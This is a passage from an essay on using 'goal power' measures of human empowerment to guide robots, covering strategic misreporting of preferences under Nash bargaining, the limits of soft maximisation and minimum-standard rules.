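A common formula doesn't guarantee honest inputs either. Stastny and colleagues point out well-known obstacles to getting agents to disclose their preferences honestly. Suppose Ann and Ben both use goal power, exchange drinks every day and divide the gains by Nash's rule. Ben pretends not to want hot chocolate, so the extra drinks seem to raise his goal power by only 0.58 bits. The rule then lets him skip his side of the exchange about one day in six. His true gain rises from 0.5 to 0.58 bits a day, and Ann's falls from 0.5 to 0.33. He could also benefit from hiding goals under Heitzig and Potham's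 population formula, which gives priority to people who seem less empowered.

Any single measure also leaves things out. Heitzig and Potham expect theirs to miss subtle but important aspects of power, which a robot that fully maximised the measure might damage. Their 2025 paper recommended soft maximisation partly for this reason, but soft maximisation gives limited protection. With β = 5, as in their simulation, a robot choosing between two actions that differ by 1 bit takes the higher-scoring one 97% of the time, even if the measure misses something important about that action.

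Agents could instead share a minimum standard and otherwise keep their own measures. Heitzig and Potham mention that a robot could pursue some other aim provided that human power never falls below its starting level, though this condition may not always be possible to meet. Ann and Ben could likewise agree that no change to a machine may lower its owner's goal power. Ann could still collect lamps, and nobody could take away Ben's coffee. But the rule would also stop Ann from giving up her own coffee button for three lamps, a trade that gains her 1 bit by her own measure.
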